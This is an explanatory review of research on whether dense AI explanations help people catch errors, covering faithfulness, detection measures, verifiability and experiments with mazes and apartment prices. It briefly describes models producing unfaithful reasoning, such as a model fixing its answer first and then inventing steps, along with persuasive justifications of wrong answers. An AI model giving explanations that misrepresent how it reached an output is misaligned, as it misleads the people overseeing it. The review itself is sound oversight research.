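# Do technically dense explanations help or hinder people checking AI outputs?

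## What it means to check an AI output, and how checking is measured

AI systems often give an explanation along with an answer. A chatbot prints the steps of a calculation, a diagnostic system shades the part of a scan that most influenced its diagnosis, and a mathematics model produces a proof that may run to dozens of pages. Employers, regulators and developers hope that people will use this material to catch mistakes. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that people can rely on an automated system so heavily that they miss its errors. A longer or more technical explanation might help people find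 errors by giving them more to check, but the extra reading might also get in their way.

A question from an Indian engineering entrance exam asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. The right answer is π²/4 − 2. Suppose an AI system answers π²/4 + 2 and supplies a page of working. It uses the fact that x² cos x is an even function (it has the same value at x and −x) to remove the exponential, then integrates by parts twice. In the second integration it writes −1 instead of 1, but everything else is correct and reads well. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put this question to people in an experiment. The AI's answer in the experiment was right, but some participants also saw a list of ways it could have gone wrong, which included this sign error.

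### Right, sound, faithful

A reviewer who receives the page has three separate questions to answer: whether the output is right, whether the explanation is sound (its statements are true and its steps support the output), and whether the explanation is faithful (it correctly reports how the system arrived at the output).

Here the output is wrong and the explanation is unsound, and a reader cannot tell from the page alone whether the explanation is faithful. The reviewer could reject the output without reading the working. The function being integrated never exceeds 0.55 and the interval is about 3.14 wide, so the answer must be below 1.8, but the output, π²/4 + 2, is about 4.5.

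A correct output can also come with unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), AI answers were correct on 117 of 146 competition problems with definite answers, but human checkers judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of those 117. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a much lower rate of poor reasoning, with 66 of 996 correct answers scoring 3 or less on a scale of process quality. The two figures do not really conflict, because scoring above 3 on that scale is a much easier test to pass than having sound reasoning.

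If every statement in a deductive explanation is true and every step is valid, the output is right. A full derivation of a wrong answer therefore always contains an error for the reviewer to find. Other kinds of explanation don't guarantee this. For example, a list of symptoms that favour a diagnosis may be entirely accurate even though the diagnosis is wrong.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that even an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful, because the model may have reached the same conclusion another way. Developers can't just look up how the model did it, since its strategies are encoded in the billions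 of computations behind every word, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The same article describes a calculation in which Anthropic's model Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps that led to it. Someone reading those steps could easily think Claude had used them to get the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights parts of the text it has judged. It highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would misrepresent the model's reasoning every time. Better user performance is therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether it is faithful does not help either, since anyone who already understood the model would not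 need the explanation.

Researchers test faithfulness by interfering with the model or its input. They delete the words that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or they scramble the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and see whether the explanation changes. If the explanation stays the same after the weights are scrambled, the method that produced it explains nothing about the model, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is by degrees.

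### The kinds of explanation

How much faithfulness matters to a reviewer depends on what kind of explanation is on the screen. The examples below are invented.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Visible coefficients | A house-price model lists the amount it adds for each bathroom and each square metre. |
| Heatmap | Red shading on a chest X-ray marks the area that most affected the prediction. |
| Reasoning trace | Before its answer, a language model produces several hundred words of working, including restarts. |
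| Summary of a trace | A second model cuts that working down to a paragraph. |
| Post-hoc explanation | After the answer "A", a model writes a paragraph on why A is correct. |
| Feature (interpretability) | Researchers link a pattern of activity inside a model to the concept "bridge". |
| Circuit | Researchers pick out a small part of the model's computation that, they claim, makes it close brackets correctly. |
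| Attribution graph | A diagram shows which features influenced which others on the way to one particular answer. |
| Proof | A chain of deductions leads from accepted facts to a theorem; in a formal proof, a program can check every link. |

The word "feature" has an older sense too. In a simple statistical model it means an input variable, such as the number of bathrooms.

Faithfulness hardly matters for a proof, because if the deductions hold, the theorem is true however the model found them. It matters a great deal for a heatmap, which amounts to a claim about the model. Shading over a hospital's printed label in the corner of an X-ray is a good reason to doubt the diagnosis only if the model relied on the label. The coefficients of a simple additive model are the computation itself, so a reader who sees all of them can see how the model calculated a price, but can still miss that the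 price is absurd.

Text from language models is harder to classify because several kinds look alike. Palod and colleagues took reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1, had GPT-4o-mini summarise them in under 250 words, and had DeepSeek V3 write post-hoc explanations. They instructed DeepSeek V3 to explain why the predicted answer was correct, whether or not it was, so participants who read a post-hoc explanation of a wrong answer were reading an argument for that answer. Palod and colleagues add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of the raw traces.

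### What makes an explanation dense

Technical density is how much a reader must process, and must already know, to follow an explanation. It has four components, which experimenters have mostly studied separately. They are the explanation's length, the number of parts it contains (such as steps in a derivation, coefficients on a screen or nodes in an attribution graph), its vocabulary (such as "even function" or "integration by parts"), and its notation, meaning the symbols in a formula or formal proof.

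An explanation's length and its use of notation or technical terms can vary independently. A three-line proof in symbols is short but heavy in notation, while a ten-page account of why a bank refused a loan can be written entirely in everyday words. Density also depends on the reader. Most people who haven't studied mathematics at university would be stuck at "integration by parts", a term any mathematics graduate knows.

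Ready-made explanations usually differ in more than one way. A summary is shorter than the trace it came from, but it also drops the restarts and second thoughts, which may have been the reader's best warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in an experiment that used language models, not people, as reviewers. The reviewers saw a restaurant recommendation with no trace, or with a trace of four, seven or eight steps. The longer traces also contained more assurances that someone had checked the evidence, and the effect on the reviewers varied with those assurances rather than with length alone. An effect attributed to longer explanations may therefore come from something else that changed with the length.

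### Detection, false alarms and over-reliance

To test whether people catch errors, experimenters need material whose errors they already know. Some plant the errors themselves. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) took sound reasoning about moral scenarios and removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Others, like Palod and colleagues, collect a model's own wrong answers. Planting errors gives experimenters more control, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

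The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs or flawed explanations that readers flag as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs or sound explanations that they flag. Neither rate means much alone, because a reader who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Park and colleagues therefore included unaltered reasoning, and readers reported an error in 15.5% of it.

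Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output. If the reader can only accept or reject, the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the detection rate. Published definitions of over-reliance differ. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) counts every case in which a person gives the same answer as a mistaken AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes only people who first gave a different answer, and counts those who then switched to the AI's wrong one. The first definition counts someone who made the same mistake unaided as over-reliant, while the second excludes them, so percentages from such studies are not directly comparable.

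Asking people whether they trust a system or understood its explanation does not show whether they told good advice from bad in a given case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concluded that neither trust ratings nor the rate of agreement with the AI can show this. Park and colleagues measured trust, agreement and detection. They found a correlation of 0.82 between self-reported trust and agreement, while people who trusted the AI more tended to detect less of its bad advice.

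Self-reported understanding is no better a measure. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them see how the model reached its answer. Participants rated the post-hoc arguments highest, even though a different model had written them. They felt they had learned how the first model worked when they had learned nothing about it.

### How accuracy can rise while fewer errors are caught

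Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a reader judges correctly, can also mislead badly, though it seems a safer measure. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies used it. In an invented example, 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and a reader judges all 100, first without an explanation and then with one.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
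| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 25% | 10% |

The explanation raises the reader's accuracy by eight points, but the reader also accepts 14 wrong outputs instead of 10. A reader who accepted every output without reading it would score 80%, which is higher than the accuracy in either column.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of a fault the person wants before rejecting. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

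d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate (here, the detection rate), F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With the explanation, d′ rises from 0.67 to 0.76 and c rises from 0.34 to 0.90. The reader is only slightly better at telling good outputs from bad ones, but much more willing to accept outputs. If sensitivity (d′) had not changed, the same drop in false alarms would still have raised accuracy to about 77%.

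Experiments have found such shifts. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 83.8% of correct recommendations and overrode 29.1% of wrong ones when the recommendations came with predicted outcomes. Across all conditions, the figures were 81.6% and 35.1%. Benk and Miller asked 290 participants to look for hidden themes in sets of words. They found that the criterion shifted between designs, with no significant difference in accuracy. The criterion can also shift toward rejection. Some of the language models that Chen and colleagues tested rejected more correct work as the traces got longer.

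Readiness to accept AI outputs can be useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking mathematically and finds that it improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person, and can reduce it when the AI is worse. Whether readiness to accept does more good than harm also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the invented example, the explanation prevents 12 false alarms but lets through 4 more errors, so it does net harm if a missed error is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. That is surely the case for a drug dose and surely not for a film recommendation.

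The share of wrong outputs in a study matters just as much. Suppose the reader keeps the same detection and false alarm rates while that share changes:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Accuracy if the reader accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 87% | 95% |
| 20% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 30% | 67.5% | 72% | 70% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 60% | 50% |

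Although the reader behaves the same way in every row, the explanation appears very helpful when errors are rare and slightly harmful when half the outputs are wrong. The crossover comes when about 43% of outputs are wrong.

Experimenters have chosen quite different accuracy rates for the AI. Benk and Miller used an AI that was right 70% of the time. Palod and colleagues chose 50%, arguing that with a nearly perfect AI, people who trust every answer are usually right, so every kind of explanation looks good. Their "false trust" measure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also depends on how many of the AI's answers are wrong. For the invented reader with an explanation, it is 16% when a fifth of the outputs are wrong and 44% when half are.

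Detection and false alarm rates do not shift automatically in this way, so they are better for comparing studies. They may still shift because people change how carefully they check. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may stop looking for errors, so an experiment in which half the answers are wrong could well overstate the detection rate the same person would achieve with a system that errs one time in fifty.

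## Why density could help or hinder: the theory

Whether a dense explanation helps or hinders a reviewer depends on the reader, the task and what the extra detail contains.

### The case for more detail

Readers can only point to a faulty step if the explanation includes it. In the integral problem, the wrong answer came from a −1 that should have been 1. A summary might read "by symmetry the exponential drops out, and integrating by parts twice gives π²/4 + 2", which describes a sound method but leaves out the step with the error. Someone could still catch the error by redoing the integral, or by noticing that the answer is impossibly large, but the explanation would not have helped them.

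Omissions are also harder to spot in short explanations. If a full derivation divides by a quantity without ruling out zero, a careful reader can notice the gap because the surrounding steps are shown. A two-sentence version leaves out nearly every step, so one more missing step doesn't stand out. Specialists can gain the most from the detail because they know which steps usually go wrong. For example, a pharmacist can check a dose if the explanation gives the patient's weight, kidney function and the formula, but not if it only says that the dose suits the patient's profile.

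This argument has a mathematical version for statistical models. Jessica Hullman, on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, describes a talk by the theorist Ulrike von Luxburg on Shapley values, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. The usual version gives each variable one number. If two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together, it splits the danger between them, so the reader can't see that the combination causes it. An extension adds terms for pairs of variables, then triples, and so on. It reproduces the model faithfully once the terms cover the largest group of variables that interact. But a model with 20 inputs has 20 single terms, 210 terms with pairs included, and more than a million if all 20 can interact. The complete explanation of a complex model is therefore too long for anyone to read, and one short enough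 to read may leave out what matters.

Most explanations are far less extreme, and among these a fuller one can work better. In the experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, one of which had 210 people correct spelling and grammar, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, and full explanations reduced it further. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

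### The case for less

Working memory holds the information a person is using, and it has room for only a few items at a time. A reader at line 30 of a proof may need a definition from line 4 and an exception from line 22, and has to go back for whichever one they have forgotten. Psychologists call the demand on working memory cognitive load, and training reduces it. A mathematician treats "integrate by parts" as a single step, while a beginner has to keep track of the formula, the choice of parts and the signs. Some experiments that showed people a model's workings have directly measured the effects of overload.

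Reading also takes time. *VArify* (2026) points out that even a seemingly convenient list of citations can commit the user to a long review of sources.

Technical prose may also make an answer seem authoritative before anyone has checked it. *VArify* cites a study in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) trusted wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking visualisations. Polished writing can have a similar effect. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate another model's arithmetic, and looked at the wrong answers that these raters accepted when they saw the answer alone. When the raters also saw the model's working, they caught 71.7% of these errors at one stage of the model's training, and 60.2% after a further stage in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.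 Zhu and colleagues suspect that this further training made all the working more fluent, including the working behind wrong answers.

### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Its standard of success is "complementary performance", in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

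Their main example is a maze. The AI says that a path to the exit exists and draws it. A person can check this by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, they would have to solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. Computer scientists know many problems where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. For example, if the AI colours a network with three colours and claims that no two linked points match, a person can check the claim by looking once at each link.

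If checking is easy, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would take the AI's answer when it is right and solve the remaining 90% of cases unaided, for an overall accuracy of 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%.

On this view, whether density helps depends on what the detail is for. Suppose an AI recommends one of three exits as having the shortest route. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing only the route to that exit would not help much, while drawing the shortest route to each of the three would. The second explanation is three times as long, but the reader needs the extra routes to make the comparison, and would still have to trust that each route is the shortest one to its exit. By contrast, a printout of every weight in a large linear model is complete and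 faithful, but no one could use it to check a particular answer.

They support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation enabled verification in five, all of which showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the remaining three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

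The perfect split is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results had been published. Some of their decisions were close calls. For example, they classified a written rationale for questions about a long document as unverifiable in one study, but an interactive rationale for a similar task as verifiable in another. Also, 17 of the 21 failures used feature importance, which tells people how much each input variable or word counted towards the prediction, so the failures may partly reflect other weaknesses of that format.

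Older research on groups supports the theory. Psychologists found that one member with the right answer to a puzzle can persuade the others if the answer is "demonstrable". For an answer to be demonstrable, the group must share a language or a mathematical system and have enough information. The members who could not solve the puzzle must know enough to recognise a solution, and the one who did must have the ability, motivation and time to show it. The need for enough information favours longer explanations, while the limits on time and on what the others know favour shorter ones. Mathematicians accept proofs through a related social process.

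Even a checkable explanation helps only if readers could not have checked the answer without it. Zhu and colleagues gave 19 undergraduates competition mathematics problems with an AI's answers. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the AI's working and 80.9% with it. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, so it could easily be chance, but the working didn't help much. Language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% accuracy when they saw the same kind of working.

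### Explanations that only raise doubt

Some explanations can make a reader suspicious of an answer even though they can't prove one right, like the heatmap that shades a hospital's label instead of the lung. Fok and Weld accept this but argue that it seldom improves decisions. If an AI gives a credible reason for a wrong answer, the reader has no cause for suspicion. The reader may also reject a correct answer because the AI reached it for a bad reason. Even a reader who doesn't make that mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch.

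Some evidence suggests that doubt is more useful than this. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations based on examples helped people and AI together outperform either alone, while explanations based on features increased over-reliance. Fok and Weld treat the study as an exception and say that such successes depend on especially glaring errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations by themselves made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when the explanations of wrong answers were visibly inconsistent. An inconsistency gives readers a reason to stop, even though they can't tell from it what the right answer is or be certain that the given one is wrong.

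Part of the disagreement comes from different standards of success. Complementary performance requires a better final answer, but a reviewer who can send work back just has to notice that something is wrong. The word "only" in the verification argument is too strong for that job. Such a reviewer could, however, raise many false alarms. In *Right Is Not Enough*, human checkers found the reasoning sound in only about half of the correct answers to competition problems, so a reviewer who rejected every answer with unsound reasoning would have rejected the other half.

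### Checking as a choice

Neither argument explains why people who could check an answer often don't. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh, not always consciously, the drawbacks and benefits of doing the task themselves, verifying the AI's answer, or accepting it. Accepting takes no effort but risks an error. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes verifying so much easier that people prefer it to the alternatives, and has no effect if reading it is as hard as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention clinicians who had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated.

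Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for a simpler choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem alone. A rational person accepts when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the human are right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. Say the person would be right 85% of the time and the AI 80%, the effort costs 1, and the reward and penalty are 5 each. The threshold is 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, so the person accepts the AI's answer despite being the better judge. In an experiment with 180 people, a bonus for solving problems independently, targeted at cases where the AI was unsure, reduced over-reliance and improved results. A flat bonus led people to game the payments.

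Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to say which of a maze's four possible exits was the real one. Easy mazes were 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as a list of written directions ("left, up, right…"). When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it. In the first study, those with easy and medium mazes answered 30 test questions, six of them with wrong suggestions, and those with hard mazes had half as many.

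The table gives the main comparisons. The differences are estimates on the scale of a statistical model, not percentage points. A positive number means more over-reliance in the condition named first.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Easy: suggestion only vs highlighted route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1 | | Medium: suggestion only vs highlighted route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
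| 1 | | Hard: suggestion only vs highlighted route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | 340, half from Study 1 | Medium: written directions vs highlighted route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | | Hard: written directions vs highlighted route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 4 | 114 | Hard: bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per correct maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4 | | Hard: suggestion only vs highlighted route | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

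The highlighted route clearly reduced over-reliance only in hard mazes. It also raised accuracy there, so people were not just rejecting more suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in medium mazes but didn't find a clear one. The written directions gave the same information as the highlighted route, but people who got them over-relied about as much as people who got no explanation. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, summarises the study as finding that simple explanations of hard tasks reduced over-reliance and complex ones did not.

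Study 3 tested the limit of this effect using only hard mazes. It added 31 people to groups from the earlier studies. For 16 of them, the highlighting stopped where the AI's route hit a wall, and for the other 15 it changed colour there. The colour-change group showed no over-reliance, which is striking, though its 15 people saw only three wrong suggestions each, 45 in total.

In Study 5, 76 people chose repeatedly between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller payment for a maze that also had an explanation. The smaller payment moved up or down after each choice until the two options were worth about the same to them. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. In the second comparison, 100 credits were worth ten cents, so the difference was less than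 two cents.

The maze experiments are good evidence that readers respond to how much effort checking takes. They are weaker evidence about how much detail to give people, because the written and highlighted routes had the same content in different formats. Every wrong suggestion also came with a visible flaw, which real explanations may not have. A real system presumably couldn't highlight the exact step where it went wrong, because if it could identify the mistake, it would have avoided it.

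A broader worry is that the account can be made to fit almost any result. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies that asked questions about Wikipedia passages, with one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped early because they saw no sign of a large effect, and concluded that the hard version was too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed. That is plausible, but if researchers judge how much effort a task takes only after seeing the result, no result can disprove the account. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also doubts that the account applies to AI explanations in general.

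Saving effort doesn't always lead to better checking. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) used a board-style game and a simulated radiology task. Explanations made people faster but did not reduce their over-reliance on the system, and sometimes increased it. People may have used the saved effort to finish sooner rather than to check more carefully. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated how habits spread among users and found that making verification easier didn't, on its own, reduce the harm from over-reliance, because simulated users still copied others who weren't checking.

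### When reading pays

An invented example shows how a more revealing explanation can lead to fewer caught errors. Reading an explanation is worthwhile if

(chance of an error) × (chance that reading finds it) × (loss from a missed error) > cost of reading

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and each missed error costs 100.

| | Chance that reading finds the error | Expected saving | Cost of reading | Worth reading? |
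|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 30% | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Dense explanation, ordinary reader | 70% | 7 | 10 | No |
| Dense explanation, expert | 70% | 7 | 4 | Yes |

When 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, readers of the short explanation catch 30 of the errors. An ordinary reader given the dense explanation sensibly leaves it unread and catches none, while an expert given the same explanation catches 70.

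The ranking of the explanations depends on how often the outputs are wrong. If 20% are wrong, the dense explanation saves the ordinary reader 14 units and takes 10 to read, while the short one saves 6 and takes 2, so both give a net gain of 4. Above 20%, the dense one is better. If only 1% are wrong, none of the three explanations is worth reading, even for the expert.

The calculation leaves out false alarms, and it assumes that readers know the error rate and bear the loss themselves. If confident technical prose leads someone to believe that only 5% of outputs are wrong, reading the short explanation seems to save 1.5 but takes effort worth 2, so they don't read that one either. They would also skip it if half the loss fell on someone else, such as a patient or an employer.

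The example also shows why it can be a mistake to blame the reader. Someone who skips the dense explanation and accepts a wrong output counts as over-reliant if the decision is judged by how it turned out, even though skipping the explanation was the better bet. Hullman objects to defining over-reliance this way, as do Fok and Weld.

### Predictions that separate the views

Under almost any of these theories, experts should handle dense explanations better than novices, so comparing the two groups won't do much to show which theory is right. Researchers would learn more by changing whether people have to read the whole explanation. Suppose everyone must read every line, and half get a full derivation while the others get a summary that omits the faulty step. If the main obstacle is that short explanations hide errors, people given the derivation should catch the error more often. If it is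 the effort of reading, they should still catch it more often, but lose that advantage once they are free to skip the derivation. If it is working memory, the derivation may not help even when people have to read it all, because they can read every line of an argument without following it.

On the cost-benefit account, higher pay should shrink the disadvantage of dense explanations because it gives people a reason to spend more effort. It should help much less if an explanation overloads the reader's working memory, which higher pay does not enlarge.

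If technical language makes answers seem more authoritative, people should accept more right answers and more wrong ones, even when the language adds no information and they barely read it. In signal detection terms, their criterion for flagging an error would rise, while their sensitivity, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, would stay about the same. Under the cost-benefit account, there is no reason for an unread explanation to be worse than none. Unread explanations were no worse than none in the maze tasks, but those explanations were lists of left and right turns, which don't sound very authoritative.

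A test of the verification argument should hold explanation length constant. One group would get details that let them check the answer, and the other would get an equally long account of how the model weighed its inputs. If Fok and Weld are right, only the first group should make better decisions, and shortening the second group's explanation should not help, even if it becomes easier to read. If doubt is useful by itself, the second group should also catch more errors when the model's reasoning looks odd, but it should reject more correct answers too.

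## Experiments that show people more or less of a model's workings

Some of the earliest tests of these theories used models simple enough to show in full, such as linear models. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. An experimenter can show the whole calculation on a screen, hide it, or make it longer without changing the predictions. The main studies of this kind date from 2013 to 2019, before chatbots made written explanations common.

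### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model.

Some participants had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had one with eight, which also included bedrooms, maintenance fees and distance from the subway. Within each group, some saw the coefficients and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. The two-input formula was

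price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom came to $840,000.

Everyone got the same predictions, which is the strength of the design. A simple model and a complex one usually give different answers, so people might trust one more just because its answers look better. Here both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two predictions matched after rounding to the nearest $100,000 (with one exception, described below). They also assigned people to displays at random, so differences in behaviour between the groups must come from the display.

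Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. Those with a model practiced on ten apartments with feedback, then went through twelve more. For each of these twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were chosen to make the models go wrong. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000. The two-input model valued it at $1.19 million and the eight-input model at $1.10 million, the one case where their predictions didn't match. The other was an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which both models valued at about $1.5 million. The models went wrong because they added $350,000 for each bathroom, even when there were few bedrooms.

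Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused participants.

### What the coefficients changed

The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of making the coefficients visible. These figures are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
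|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction, two inputs | 0.63 better | 0.76 better |
| Guessing the model's prediction, eight inputs | 0.18 worse | 0.31 worse |
| Own estimate, ordinary apartments | 0.15 further from the model | 0.15 further from the model |
| Own estimate, three-bathroom apartment | 0.19 closer to the model | 0.34 closer to the model |

Seeing the model's coefficients helped people predict its output when there were two coefficients but hindered them when there were eight. People shown all eight could have calculated the prediction exactly, but this would have taken eight multiplications for each apartment, and they did worse than people who had seen only past predictions.

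On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price. The gap was about $37,000 on a prediction of $1.5 million in Experiment 1, and about $6,700 on a prediction of around $150,000 in Experiment 2, nearly twice as large relative to the prediction.

The researchers had also expected people to follow a visible two-input model more closely than a hidden eight-input one on ordinary apartments, where following the model helped on average. The difference was only 0.06 standard deviations in each experiment, and not significant. People who saw coefficients followed the model slightly less on ordinary apartments, although this effect was only borderline in Experiment 2 (p = 0.07). They departed from the model a little more when it was useful and less when it was badly wrong. A general rise in trust would have brought them closer to the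 model in both cases, so in signal detection terms this looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a shift in the criterion.

The real two-bathroom apartment gives weaker evidence. Showing people the coefficients had no significant effect on how far their estimates were from the model's price, but people who saw them made estimates further from the actual sale price in both experiments. The two results from Experiment 1 are hard to reconcile, because when the model overprices an apartment, an estimate further from the true price is usually closer to the model's. The finding about mistakes therefore rests mostly on an invented apartment with no true price.

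After seeing the data, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also noticed that people with the visible eight-input model did worst overall. On ordinary apartments, this group's errors were about 0.20 standard deviations larger than those of the other groups with a model in Experiment 1, and 0.45 larger in Experiment 2. Chance is a less likely explanation because the pattern appeared in both experiments, but the researchers had not registered it as a hypothesis.

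The researchers never asked participants to flag an error, so these figures don't measure how many people noticed one. A gap of $37,000 could mean a few more people spotted the problem and cut the price heavily, or that many people each took off a little more.

### Estimating first, and a warning about odd apartments

In Experiment 3, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through them again with the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured the weight of advice:

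|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5.

For people who had already made up their own minds, visible coefficients had some benefit and no measurable harm. On the three-bathroom apartment, where visible coefficients had earlier done harm, people who saw them now corrected the model's price about as much as everyone else (p = 0.85). The planned comparison between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one again showed no significant difference in how much weight people gave the model's advice. But across all four displays, people who saw coefficients gave the model about 0.23 standard deviations more weight on ordinary apartments (p = 0.001).

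In Experiment 4, 800 people used only the two-input model. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, because correctly guessing $1.5 million might have raised people's own estimates. They also added another invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For the two odd apartments, half the participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

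| How much closer to the model people stayed when they saw coefficients | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Without the message | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| With the message | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Without the message, the harm was at least as large as before, so guessing the model's prediction could not have been the only cause. With the message, neither remaining difference was significant. But the evidence that the message removed the harm is strong only for the larger apartment. A rough comparison of the two rows gives a difference of 2.6 standard errors for that apartment and 1.3 for the smaller one, which could easily be chance.

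### How far this supports information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people were too busy with the numbers to notice the odd layout. This fits Experiment 4, in which a message pointed out the layout, and Experiment 3, in which participants looked at each apartment before seeing any coefficients. The best evidence for overload may be the guessing task, in which seeing eight coefficients made people worse at predicting the model's output, even though the coefficients contained all the information they needed.

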